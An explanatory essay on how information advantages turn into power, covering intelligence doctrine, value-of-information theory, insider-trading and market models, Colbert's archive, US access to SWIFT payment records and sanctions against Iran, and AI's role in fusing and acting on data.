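# How information advantages become power: sensing, records, knowledge of intentions, and the risk of concentration under AI

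## What an information advantage is

An actor has an information advantage when it knows something that matters to a contest earlier or more accurately than its rivals, and in time to act on it. The actor may be a state, a firm, an agency or a single person. Traders and generals have always looked for such advantages, but satellites, payment records and artificial intelligence (AI) have changed how actors get them and how many they can get at once.

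Suppose a ship carrying pepper is due in a port town, where pepper sells at £10 a sack because everyone expects the cargo to arrive. A merchant receives a letter from a captain who saw the ship sink, and she buys 1,000 sacks from dealers who have not heard. A week later the news reaches the town and the price rises to £14. Her knowledge has produced no extra pepper, and the £4,000 she gains is what the dealers would have gained by keeping their sacks.

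### Data, information and intelligence

*JP 2-0*, the US military's manual on joint intelligence, distinguishes data, information and intelligence in its 2013 edition by what people have done to the material. Data is what a sensor or an observer picks up. It becomes information once someone has processed it into an intelligible form. Analysts produce intelligence by relating that information to other information and to past experience. Unlike data and information, intelligence allows a commander to anticipate events and see how the available courses of action differ. In the port town, a blank line in the harbour log is data, and the fact that the ship is three weeks late is information. The merchant's conclusion, drawn from the delay, the letter and her knowledge of the town's stocks, is intelligence because it gives her a reason to buy.

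Gaining an information advantage requires judgement at every step. The US Army's manual on information, *ADP 3-13* (2023), defines information as data in context to which a receiver assigns meaning, and gives the example of two officers. A company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the head of the main attack. The battalion commander, who has reports from elsewhere, takes the same movement for a feint. Only the officer who interprets the movement correctly has an advantage.

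### Accurate, early and decisive

An information advantage has to meet three conditions, and the merchant's profit disappears if any one of them fails. Her knowledge must be more accurate than the dealers'. If the ship had only lost a mast and arrived a week late, she would own 1,000 sacks in a falling market. Her knowledge must also come early enough. If her letter had arrived with the public news, she could not have bought pepper cheaply. Finally, it must concern something that decides the outcome. If the ship had carried a hundredth of the town's supply, the price would hardly have moved. Decision theorists measure the gain as the value of information, which is how much better the holder expects to do by deciding with the information than without it.

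An information advantage is relative to rivals and to what each side needs to know. *Understanding Information Age Warfare* (Alberts et al., 2001) criticised the habit of comparing two forces' sensors and communications, and argued that the advantage lies with the force that better meets its own information needs. A garrison with orders to hold one bridge needs to know very little, and an attacker with far better satellites cannot force it to compete over information. An actor can therefore also gain an advantage by simplifying its own plans, or by making the opponent's situation harder to read.

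Their historical example is the Normandy invasion of June 1944. Allied commanders knew the positions of all but 2 of the more than 40 divisions in two German army groups, and because they were reading German codes, they could be confident that their deception plan had worked. But during the invasion, some landing craft attacked the wrong beaches, paratroopers landed in the wrong places and aircraft bombed the wrong targets. The Allies had an information advantage in the overall campaign but often lacked one on the ground. Such an advantage is specific to a task and a time, and the US Army likewise describes information advantages as often temporary.

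### Seeing and shaping

"Control of information" can mean seeing what others cannot, as the merchant did, or shaping what others believe, through propaganda, censorship or a forged letter reporting that a safe ship is lost. An information advantage, as defined above, is the first kind of control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power, similarly distinguishes "epistemic" power, which is control of raw data and information systems, from "narrative" power, which is the ability to shape opinion and behaviour through communication.

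Military writing often doesn't separate understanding a situation from influencing other people. The US Army's official definition of information advantage, given in *Army publishes first doctrinal manual dedicated to information*, covers situational understanding, decision making and the behaviour of other actors. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Information Advantage* (2018) puts understanding and mass-customised persuasion under one heading. The vocabulary has also changed quickly. According to *The Organizational Determinants of Military Doctrine* (2023), the general in charge of US Army Cyber Command announced in 2019 that he would turn it into an "information warfare" command, and eighteen months later the command had replaced that term with "information advantage". British forces had no agreed definition of an older term, "information superiority", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's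 *Information Superiority* (2013).

Seeing and persuading deserve separate treatment because seeing usually works best when the target does not know about it, whereas persuasion needs an audience. The two help each other, as in Normandy, where the Allies learned from broken codes that the Germans believed the lie. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that epistemic power contributes to every other kind: data on markets brings economic gain, the selection of evidence steers policy, and intelligence guides weapons. They give examples but do not measure the effect. Their claim that epistemic power "amplifies" other power seems right, and implies that the gain depends on the power someone already has. The merchant needed £10,000 in cash or credit to use her letter, and a beggar with the same letter would have gained very little.

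### Capability and intention, and two kinds of power

An actor's capability is what it can do, and its intention is what it plans to do or would accept. *JP 2-0* lists the two separately as things for analysts to estimate, and one of its principles of intelligence is to accept the risk of predicting an adversary's intentions. The distinction matters because the evidence differs. An observer can count tanks and warehouses, but a plan may exist only in a few people's heads and can change overnight. In the port town, a dealer's stock of pepper is his capability, and the lowest price he would take is his intention. That price is also private information, something he knows about himself that the merchant does not.

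"Power" can also mean either power to do something or power over someone. Wentworth's online essay *Three Notions of "Power"* tells the story of Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer who knew that milkmaids who caught cowpox did not catch smallpox. In 1774 he infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them. Louis XV of France, who had power over millions of people but could not stop the disease, died of smallpox that same year. Jesty commanded nobody, but his knowledge gave him the power to protect his family, and nobody else lost anything because he had it.

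Knowledge therefore gives power to do things fairly directly, but it gives power over others only when they stand to lose from the holder knowing more and cannot easily walk away. These two kinds of power are not fully separate. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that dominance rests on credible threats, and that threats and wealth convert into each other, since a robber can use a gun to get money and money can buy a gun. Enough good deals can therefore pay for the means of coercion.

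### Three grades of result

The smallest result of an information advantage is a gain in one deal. The merchant makes her £4,000, the dealers learn to be wary of her, and the next month no one starts with an advantage.

Lasting leverage is an advantage that renews itself, so that others have to keep dealing on the holder's terms or go without. Suppose a merchant owns the only signal station on the headland and sees every ship a day before the town does. Dealers must pay her for news or trade knowing that she may be better informed. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how Google kept renewing such a lead by building new systems for storing and processing data on a very large scale. By the time competitors had an open-source equivalent, Google had moved on to the next generation.

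Strategic dominance is a position in which rivals, even acting together, can no longer stop an actor from getting its way on what matters most. The owner of the signal station is far from that position, because the dealers can pool their money and build a second station, or persuade the town council to open hers to everyone. It is hard to argue from knowledge to domination mainly because an actor can have an edge over each rival separately and still lose to all of them combined. Military terms also blur the difference between advantage and dominance. US Army Cyber Command gave "decision dominance" as the aim of its information advantage, but an enemy who decides more slowly may still have more troops.

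### From collecting to acting

Knowledge affects a contest through five successive steps: collecting information, combining it, drawing inferences, deciding and acting. AI reduces the work required for some of these steps far more than for others.

Collecting information has become easier largely without the help of AI. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* reports that the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping was taking in 70,000 new data points per second as of 2023, and that anyone with a credit card can now buy commercial imagery and signals data. Alberts and colleagues had already observed in 2001 that collection had outpaced processing and that people still had to make sense of what came in. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal argues that commanders as far back as Washington and Napoleon wanted information just as badly, and that the modern change is the ability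 to process, combine and act on data at scale.

Fusion means combining several kinds of data about the same thing to learn what none of them shows alone. In 2007 the US National Security Agency deployed a system in Iraq, the Real Time Regional Gateway, to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with material from raids, satellite images and reports of enemy movements. Grossman and Goldman report that processing the data inside Iraq cut the delay in reaching soldiers from days and weeks to hours or even minutes. Much of that gain came from doing the work in Iraq, well before today's AI models existed. AI can now inexpensively sort and match volumes of records that would overwhelm human analysts.

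AI probably saves the most labour at the inference step. A trained model can label every vehicle in every frame of video, which once took a room full of analysts. Such models can also be wrong. Grossman and Goldman point out that language models phrase their errors as fluently as correct answers, and that specialised fields such as warfare lack the large amounts of high-quality data that models depend on.

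AI saves only part of the work of deciding. A model typically produces a score, and a larger system acts when the score crosses a threshold. Computing the score takes little effort, but someone still has to set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each correct hit, and a better model does not settle that question.

How much AI helps with acting depends on the task. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the radio link between drones and their pilots, so Ukrainian operators marked the target before the drone entered the jammed area and handed control to software that tracked the target in the camera image and steered the drone into it. AI replaced the part of the action that was vulnerable to jamming, but it did not build the drone, and it would not have supplied the merchant's £10,000.

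Making one link easier may change less than it seems to. Suppose each of the five links works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then works 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Making inference perfect raises the figure to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These numbers are invented, but the failures are common enough. Grossman and Goldman list models that never leave the laboratory, data that is missing when the model has to run, and staff who aren't trained to use the result. An adversary can also attack each step, for example by poisoning the data. There is a separate dispute about whether easier fusing and inference will concentrate the advantage in a few hands or spread it more widely.

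### Analytic superiority and pre-emptive power

Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, recently used the term "analytic superiority" to describe what AI adds to an information advantage. They define it as the advantage a force gets from being able to collect and process data, build models and deploy them in military systems, while degrading or denying the adversary's ability to do the same. They stress deployment, arguing that a "good enough" model inside a working system is worth more than a better one in the laboratory, and they criticise the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 for concentrating on the most powerful models.

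Grossman and Goldman argue that larger is not necessarily better, and the Ukrainian drones, which needed a modest model in the right place, support them. This contradicts the US Defense Innovation Board's assertion, cited by Weinbaum and Shanahan in 2018, that whoever amasses and organises the most data will keep technological superiority. Grossman and Goldman's claim that a deployed model "always" wins is too strong. It holds on the day of the battle, but over several years the side with the better laboratory may well have the better deployed models too.

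*The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, a Columbia University discussion paper by Tumin and Edelmann (2025), builds on three accounts of power from political theory. Robert Dahl looked at who wins open decisions, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz at who controls the agenda, and Steven Lukes at who shapes what people want. Tumin and Edelmann propose a fourth "face" of power, which is shaping outcomes in advance by predicting them. They distinguish this from "anticipatory influence", the power to shape the information, options and expectations to which others respond. Such influence becomes pre-emptive power only when an AI system, alone or with the people who run it, can act on its forecasts. The process begins with prediction, followed by choosing which possible futures matter, prescribing a response, putting resources, rules and defaults in place, and triggering the prepared action when conditions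 are met. A bank would be exercising pre-emptive power if it forecast trouble and withdrew a customer's credit before she had missed a payment.

This is probably not a new face of power, since defaults and queues that remove options before anyone chooses look much like control of the agenda. Tumin and Edelmann reply that the older theories assumed a world made by human institutions and moving at roughly human speed. That is a fair point about a difference in degree, but they offer a conceptual sketch and measure no cases. The more useful part of their idea is that the people affected may never notice a decision they could contest.

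Analytic superiority also differs from pre-emptive power in that it requires an adversary, and the adversary adapts. Ukraine's pixel-locking drones overcame Russian jamming in 2024, but in 2025 Russia regained the advantage by guiding its own drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. On that evidence, the advantage lasted about a year. Tumin and Edelmann's examples of pre-emptive power include a hospital that uses forecasts to decide which patients to treat first, which is power to do something and involves no contest. When pre-emptive power becomes power over people, it works mainly on those already inside the system. A bank can pre-empt its own customers because it controls their accounts, but it has no such control over a competing bank.

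## When information is worth having, and when it hurts

The value of information depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a general has one army and two roads to defend. The enemy is equally likely to attack from the north or the south, and the general loses 100 if he guards the wrong road. Without more information, his expected loss is 50 whichever road he picks. Following the reports of a spy who is right 80% of the time cuts the expected loss to 20, and following a perfect spy cuts it to 0. The value of the information is the reduction in expected loss, so the first spy is worth 30 and the perfect one 50.

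A source is worth nothing if its reports could never change the decision. Suppose the general has good reason to put the chance of a northern attack at 90%. He expects to lose only 10 by guarding the north. If the ordinary spy reports an attack from the south, the report is probably wrong, because in 100 such situations he would report "south" wrongly 18 times and rightly 8 times. The general should guard the north whatever this spy reports, so the spy's value falls from 30 to zero. A perfect spy would still be worth 10.

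Suppose the odds are equal again, but the enemy has secretly recruited the spy. If the general keeps following the reports, he guards the wrong road every time and loses 100. He would lose only 50 on average by tossing a coin, so the spy's value is −50. The general doesn't need to be certain of the spy's loyalty, though. If the chance of betrayal is r, he loses 20 + 80r on average by following the reports, which is less than 50 as long as r is below 37.5%.

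The harm here comes from misplaced trust. A general who knew about the betrayal could ignore the spy and return to an expected loss of 50. The German commanders who believed the Allied deception before Normandy were worse off than that general because they were confident in false information.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his result as three conditions that are equivalent, so that if one holds, they all do:

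- The worse source is a garbled version of the better one, meaning that someone could imitate it by adding random errors to the better source's reports.
- Any strategy that is possible with the worse source is also possible with the better one.
- Every rational decision-maker does at least as well with the better source, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

The ordinary spy is a garbled version of the perfect one, since reversing one in five of the perfect spy's reports at random would make them right 80% of the time. Having no source is the extreme case of garbling. A lone decision-maker never expects to lose by receiving a more informative signal, because he can always ignore the extra information.

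Many pairs of sources are not comparable in this way. Suppose one scout always reports "north" when the attack is coming from the north, but also reports "north" half the time when it is coming from the south. A second scout always reports "south" for a southern attack, but also reports "south" for half the northern ones. If the two attacks are equally likely and equally damaging, either scout cuts the general's expected loss from 50 to 25. If the capital is in the north and losing it counts as a loss of 1,000, the first scout is still worth 25, because the general can safely act on his "south" reports, which are always right. The second scout is worth nothing, because moving south on his "south" report would leave a one-in-three chance of losing the capital, so the general stays in the north whatever he reports. If the capital were in the south, the scouts' values would be reversed.

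Blackwell's guarantee also requires the decision-maker to use the information well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can hurt someone who follows a fixed rule that is not the best response to the evidence. For example, if the general who is 90% sure of a northern attack always obeyed his spy, who is right 80% of the time, his expected loss would double from 10 to 20, even though the spy is honest and his reports are informative.

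### Between opponents

The theorem is about one person deciding alone. When other people can respond to what someone knows, more information can leave everyone worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, give an example they credit to Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess whether a card is red or black, and the second player hears the first player's guess before making her own. If they guess the same colour, each receives $2. If they guess differently, the one who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing.

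When neither player has seen the card, the second player does best by guessing the opposite colour to the first. One of them then wins $6, so each expects $3. When both have seen the card, both name the true colour and receive $2 each. Knowing the colour costs each of them $1 on average, because neither can credibly promise to guess wrong.

The same payoffs show how much secrecy is worth. If the first player secretly looks at the card, the second still guesses the opposite colour, and he wins $6 every time. If she knows that he has looked, she copies his guess and he gets only $2, less than the $3 he expected when he knew nothing. *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) argued that examples of harmful information usually compare two different games. Once both situations are part of one larger game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot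 be worse off in equilibrium. In the card game, the first player is worse off because the second player learns that he knows the colour.

Information is safer in two kinds of game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that more information cannot hurt a player, because she can always play as she would have without it and secure at least the same expected result. The general and his enemy are in this position, which is why the turned spy could hurt him only by deceiving him. According to *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019), a player in such a game also gains when the opponent's information gets worse, so jamming a radar can serve the same purpose as building one. At the other extreme, *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which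 everyone benefits from more information, roughly those where one outcome is best for all the players. Most trade and most wars fall between these extremes, because the parties disagree about how to divide the gains but can also both lose.

### Why exclusive knowledge pays

The merchant who learned of the sunken pepper ship bought 1,000 sacks from the dealers at the old price. More careful dealers would raise the price as orders came in. Kyle (1985) modelled such a market in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers set the price and fill the orders, but they see only the total and cannot tell who placed which order.

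Let v be the asset's true value and p₀ the value that everyone except the insider expects. The variance of v is Σ₀, so √Σ₀ is the typical size of a surprise. The insider orders a quantity x, and the noise traders together order u, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ. Negative orders are sales. Kyle assumes that v and u are independent and follow normal distributions. The market makers set the price p at their best estimate of v given the total order, which works out as

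p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ is how much the price rises for each extra unit ordered.

The insider knows that her order pushes the price against her. Her expected profit, (v − p₀ − λx)x, is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). Market makers who expect her to trade this way break even on average only if λ = √Σ₀/(2σᵤ). Her profit, averaged over all the news she might receive, is then ½σᵤ√Σ₀.

Suppose that pepper sells at £10, news typically changes its value by £2, and the noise traders' net order is typically 100 sacks. Each extra sack ordered then raises the price by a penny. If the merchant learns that pepper will be worth £14, she orders 200 sacks, pays about £12 each and makes £400. Ordering 400 sacks would push the price to £14 and leave her no profit. Over all the news she might learn, good or bad, large or small, she makes £100 on average. Since the market makers break even, all of her profit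 comes from the noise traders, and it would double if noise trading doubled. Without noise trading, she could make no profit, because the market makers would know that every order was hers.

Kyle solved this case for one insider, and the same algebra works for M traders who all know v. Each of them orders (v − p₀)/((M + 1)λ), and their total expected profit is σᵤ√Σ₀ × √M/(M + 1). The table gives profits as multiples of σᵤ√Σ₀, which is £200 in the pepper market. The last column shows how far, on average, the price moves from p₀ towards v.

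| Traders who know v | Total profit | Profit each | Movement towards v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 91% |

A second informed merchant reduces total profit only from £100 to £94, but the original merchant's profit falls to £47. She would therefore pay up to £53 to remain the only one who knows, while a rival would pay at most £47 to join her. With ten informed merchants, each makes less than £6, although each knows as much as the lone merchant did.

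Exclusive knowledge also lasts longer. In Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, the insider spreads out her orders, because heavy trading at the start would reveal her news and reduce her later profits. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes how Holden and Subrahmanyam added competitors with the same information. Each trades aggressively before the others can, and as the gaps between rounds shrink towards zero, the price reflects the news at once. In a model by Foster and Viswanathan, also described by Vives, competitors who hold different pieces of information trade more cautiously and wait for the others to reveal what they know. Ten merchants with copies of the same letter would therefore lose their advantage sooner than ten who had each heard a different rumour.

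These results come from an idealised market. Kyle's insider is certain of the asset's value, doesn't mind risk and never runs out of money, whereas the merchant has only her £10,000. The exact profits would change under other assumptions, but competition would still reduce them, because each trader who acts on the same knowledge moves the price against the rest.

### Private gain without social gain

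The merchant's £4,000 in the original story came entirely from the dealers. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer showed that information can be very profitable to one person and worthless to the community. He distinguished between foreknowledge (learning early what everyone will find out anyway) and discovery (learning what would otherwise stay hidden). News of the sunken ship was foreknowledge, and Jesty's use of cowpox against smallpox was a discovery.

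In Hirshleifer's example, everyone has 100 units of corn today. Next year there is a 60% chance of a good harvest, which would leave everyone with 200 units, and a 40% chance of a bad one, which would leave everyone with 80. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit only after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one that pays one unit only after a bad harvest costs 0.5.

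If one man secretly learns that the harvest will be good, he sells his 80 bad-harvest claims for 40 units and buys 133 more good-harvest claims. He will have 333 units next year, while his neighbours will have about 200. Before he knows what the news will be, the prospect of receiving it alone raises his expected utility, a measure of how well off he expects to be, from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody received the news at the same time, prices would change immediately, nobody could sell their bad-harvest claims, now worthless, and everyone would keep what they had. Expected utility would stay at 9.54, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the forecast.

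This result depends on nobody being able to change what they produce. Hirshleifer also considered a version in which each person can invest one unit of today's corn to grow 2½ more units in either a good harvest or a bad one, but not both. At the original prices the bad-harvest crop is worth more, so everyone prepares for a bad year. If everyone learns that the harvest will be good, they all switch, and the community gains corn it would otherwise have gone without. But someone who learns this secretly still prepares for a bad year, because he can sell claims to the bad-harvest crop at the old price before anyone else finds out they are worthless.

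A holder of foreknowledge does have one reason to share it. Once she has placed her bets, she profits when the news spreads and the price moves. Hirshleifer thought that inventors could profit from their discoveries in the same way. Eli Whitney spent years trying to enforce his 1794 patent on the cotton gin, with little success, but he could also have speculated on cotton and on the land that grew it. Hirshleifer acknowledged that such an inventor might have too little money to bet much, and that many other things affect the price of cotton.

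The profit someone makes from information is therefore a poor measure of what it is worth to anyone else. People may also spend far too much on getting it first, since a merchant would pay for a faster messenger even if the town gained nothing from hearing the news a day earlier.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Trading on information tends to reveal it through the price, which weakens the incentive to pay for it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that prices cannot reveal all information if information is costly. If they did, anyone could learn it for free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and someone could profit by buying some. A market with fully revealing prices therefore has no stable outcome.

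Their model solves this problem by adding noise. The supply of the asset varies at random, so an uninformed trader who sees a high price cannot tell whether others have good news or the asset is scarce. Traders who buy the information can then earn back its cost. As more traders buy it, the price becomes more informative and their advantage shrinks, until the information is worth exactly what it costs.

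Grossman and Stiglitz worked out a specific case in which some traders buy the information and others don't. The share of the information that the price doesn't reflect is (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n, where a is the traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variation in the asset that traders can pay to learn about, divided by the variation nobody can know in advance. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, about 10.5% of the information is missing from the price. If the cost halves, about 5% is missing.

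Cheaper information therefore makes markets more transparent as long as anyone can buy it at the same cost. More random noise doesn't make the market price less informative in this model, because it attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel the effect. If only one trader's costs fall, Kyle's model of a single insider fits better, and that trader's advantage can be large.

### When knowing hurts

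People may prefer to stay ignorant when news would destroy a useful bargain. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 sacks in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, her neighbour will harvest the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to split the combined harvest equally, each gets 140 sacks either way. But if a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The average harvest is still 140, but neither farmer is insured against a bad year any more. More generally, Hirshleifer concluded that in a market where nobody can change production, people who dislike risk would pay a forecaster to stay silent until they had finished trading.

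Being better informed than a trading partner can also make the partner refuse to deal. George Akerlof gave the classic account in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose three dealers each have a sack of pepper. The sacks are worth £4, £8 and £12 to the dealers, depending on quality, and each is worth £1 more to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. If the dealers couldn't tell either, they would value a sack at £8 on average and the buyer at £9, so all three would sell. But the dealers do know, so at £9 the owner of the best sack refuses to sell. The remaining two are worth only £7 on average to the buyer, and at that price the owner of the middling sack also refuses. Only the worst sack sells, for £5 at most. The two dealers with better pepper lose a sale because they know its quality and the buyer doesn't.

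Kyle's market makers have a milder defence. They keep trading, but the more private information they suspect, the faster they raise the price as orders come in. A merchant with a reputation for good sources may therefore have to trade through someone else, or show the dealers her letters before they will sell to her. Refusing to deal protects only people who can do without the trade, so it doesn't help dealers who must buy from the owner of the only signal station.

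Seeing what a rival has done can be a disadvantage too. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. Suppose two importers with no costs bring pepper to a town where the price per sack is £12 minus £1 for every 100 sacks they bring in total. If neither sees the other's order, each brings 400 sacks and earns £1,600. If one orders first and knows that the other will see his order, he orders 600 sacks. Her best response is to bring only 300, so she earns £900 while he earns £1,800. She would have earned £1,600 if he had known that she couldn't see his order.

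Thomas Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat cannot move someone who cannot receive it. If an extortionist writes to a shopkeeper demanding £50 and threatening to break her window, which would cost her £200, paying is the cheaper choice once she reads the letter. But if he knows that she is away and won't see it, the letter cannot get him any money, and breaking the window would only risk arrest. Her ignorance protects her only because he knows about it. If he wrongly believes that she has read the letter, he may break the window to make his next threat more convincing. Her ignorance also protects her only from someone who needs her to comply. A burglar who plans to break in anyway gains from her absence, and she would have been better off with a warning.

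## Ledgers, payment networks and market data

People who keep records of other people's business routinely get useful news, whereas the merchant who learned of the sunken pepper ship was lucky to get a letter. A ledger lists who paid whom, how much and when, and who still owes what.

Suppose all the pepper dealers in the port town use the same bank. The banker sees that one dealer has started paying his porters late, has borrowed against his warehouse and must repay £2,000 on Friday. The banker can tell from the ledger that this dealer has to raise money by Friday and will accept a poor price, even though it contains nothing about the future price of pepper. The lowest price a seller would take is normally private, but a list of his debts can reveal it. A banker who also trades in pepper could buy the dealer's stock cheaply, or refuse to extend the loan and take the warehouse.

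Records give their keeper an advantage even over someone who once knew the same facts. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe a customer who disputes a refused loan. The company can quote archived conversations, while the customer has no comparable record. The company's advantage depends on how long its records last, how accurate they are, and how well staff can search and combine them. Dorri and Zwick don't test their theory. A customer who kept copies could remove much of the imbalance but still couldn't compare his case with thousands of others, as the company can.

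### Colbert's archive

Jean-Baptiste Colbert ran Louis XIV's finances from the 1660s until he died in 1683. The historian Jacob Soll describes his methods in *The Information Master* (2009). Colbert had managed the private fortune of Cardinal Mazarin, the previous chief minister, and knew how merchants kept their books. In 1661 the king had the superintendent of finances, Nicolas Fouquet, arrested, and Colbert used Fouquet's papers and accounts to build the case against him.

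Colbert then had royal officials report from the provinces on taxes, land, trade and the leading families. He kept their reports with old charters and copies of legal documents in an archive that his librarians searched on his behalf. Combining these records was an early form of fusion. A report could show what revenue a bishop or nobleman collected, and a charter could show that the right to collect it belonged to the king.

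Louis XIV carried small notebooks, prepared under Colbert, that summarised the kingdom's income and spending. After Colbert died, the king gave them up and rival ministers divided the work. The crown still had its records, but nobody combined them as Colbert had. Good accounts also did little to keep Louis from fighting expensive wars, and he left enormous debts when he died in 1715.

### How the US Treasury came to read SWIFT messages

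A bank sees its own customers' payments, but a company that carries messages between banks can see payments all over the world. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, is a cooperative of financial institutions with its headquarters near Brussels. It carries payment messages but doesn't move the money. When a customer in Lagos pays a supplier in Hamburg, the bank in Lagos sends a SWIFT message with the names, amount and date, and the banks involved then adjust their accounts with each other.

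*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) reports that a group of European and US banks set up SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a competitor, First National City Bank of New York, was developing. The founders did not plan to build a surveillance tool. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

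In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, and for most of the decade it argued that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that governments should go to the banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a complete copy of its data at a centre in Virginia, within reach of US law. The subpoena programme remained secret until the New York Times reported it in June 2006.

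The messages let investigators start from one suspect's account, find out who had sent him money, and then see whom else those people had paid, although a payment record doesn't show why money was sent. Juan Zarate, a former Treasury official, wrote that this could expose previously unknown links, and the European Commission later called the programme important and efficient. Both judgements come from governments that ran the programme or benefited from it, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks it prevented.

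European politicians objected on privacy grounds. At the end of 2009 SWIFT began storing messages between European banks on servers in Europe, and the Treasury then needed an agreement with the European Union (EU) to keep reading them. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that summer. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared what it found.

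### Watching and excluding

Farrell and Newman use SWIFT to explain how a network built for business can give a state power over other states. Banks want to reach as many other banks as possible, so they join the payment network that most banks already use, which makes it more attractive to the next bank. Over time, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Leaving a hub is hard because a bank that leaves by itself can no longer reach the others, and anyone building a rival hub has to persuade many banks to move together.

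A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". The advantage depends on users not being able to leave that system easily.

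To use a hub for surveillance, a state needs physical access to it or legal authority over it. It also needs staff who can interpret the data and laws that let its agencies demand it. Europe's privacy laws limit what companies may collect and store, which makes it harder for European governments to monitor hubs on their own territory. Governments sometimes buy personal data that they could not easily demand.

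A state can exclude a target from a network only if it has the power to order the hub to refuse service and the target has no good substitute. If several states have authority over the hub, they may have to agree. Domestic law and policy can allow surveillance but not exclusion. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could make internet companies hand over data, but it had committed itself to an open internet and had few legal ways to make them cut off a country.

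The Iranian case shows how exclusion works. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's negotiators later made reconnection one of their main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

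Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have struggled to get Iranian institutions cut off from SWIFT against united European opposition. The events of 2018 suggest that it needed less European support than they thought. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement and threatened new sanctions. The EU objected, but SWIFT still cut off key Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

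Watching and excluding also work against each other. A government can secretly read a bank's messages for years, but it cannot secretly disconnect the bank. Disconnecting it stops its messages from passing through the hub and shows every other government that it could be cut off too.

### Ways around the hub

States have tried for more than a century to avoid depending on hubs that others control. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and Germany responded to British control of the undersea cables by developing wireless. After 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars or SWIFT. Few firms wanted to risk their business in the United States to sell to Iran, and INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods in 2020, before its owners closed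 it in 2023.

China's alternative is the Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015 and settles payments in yuan. The People's Bank of China reported that CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than the year before. By mid-2025 it had more than 170 direct participants and about 1,500 indirect ones. CHIPS, the US clearing house for large dollar payments, settles about $1.8 trillion every working day, nearly twenty times as much as CIPS. In SWIFT's figures for mid-2025, the yuan accounted for about 3% of payments by value and the dollar for nearly half.

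SWIFT carries payment instructions, whereas CIPS mainly settles payments, although it can carry messages too. Many indirect participants in CIPS still send their instructions to a direct participant over SWIFT, so a payment that goes through CIPS may still be visible through SWIFT. A bank that stops using SWIFT but still pays in dollars will usually need a US bank at some point.

Every bank that joins CIPS reduces the harm that exclusion from SWIFT can do, even if CIPS never overtakes SWIFT, because a sanctioned bank needs only one payment route that works. The growth of CIPS also gives China its own hub for monitoring payments.

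### Counting cars from space

In financial markets, an investor can buy information about other people's businesses without authority over any hub. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how shops were doing. In 2011, RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts taken from satellite images. Katona, Painter and colleagues studied who gained and who lost from the sale of this data in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (2025).

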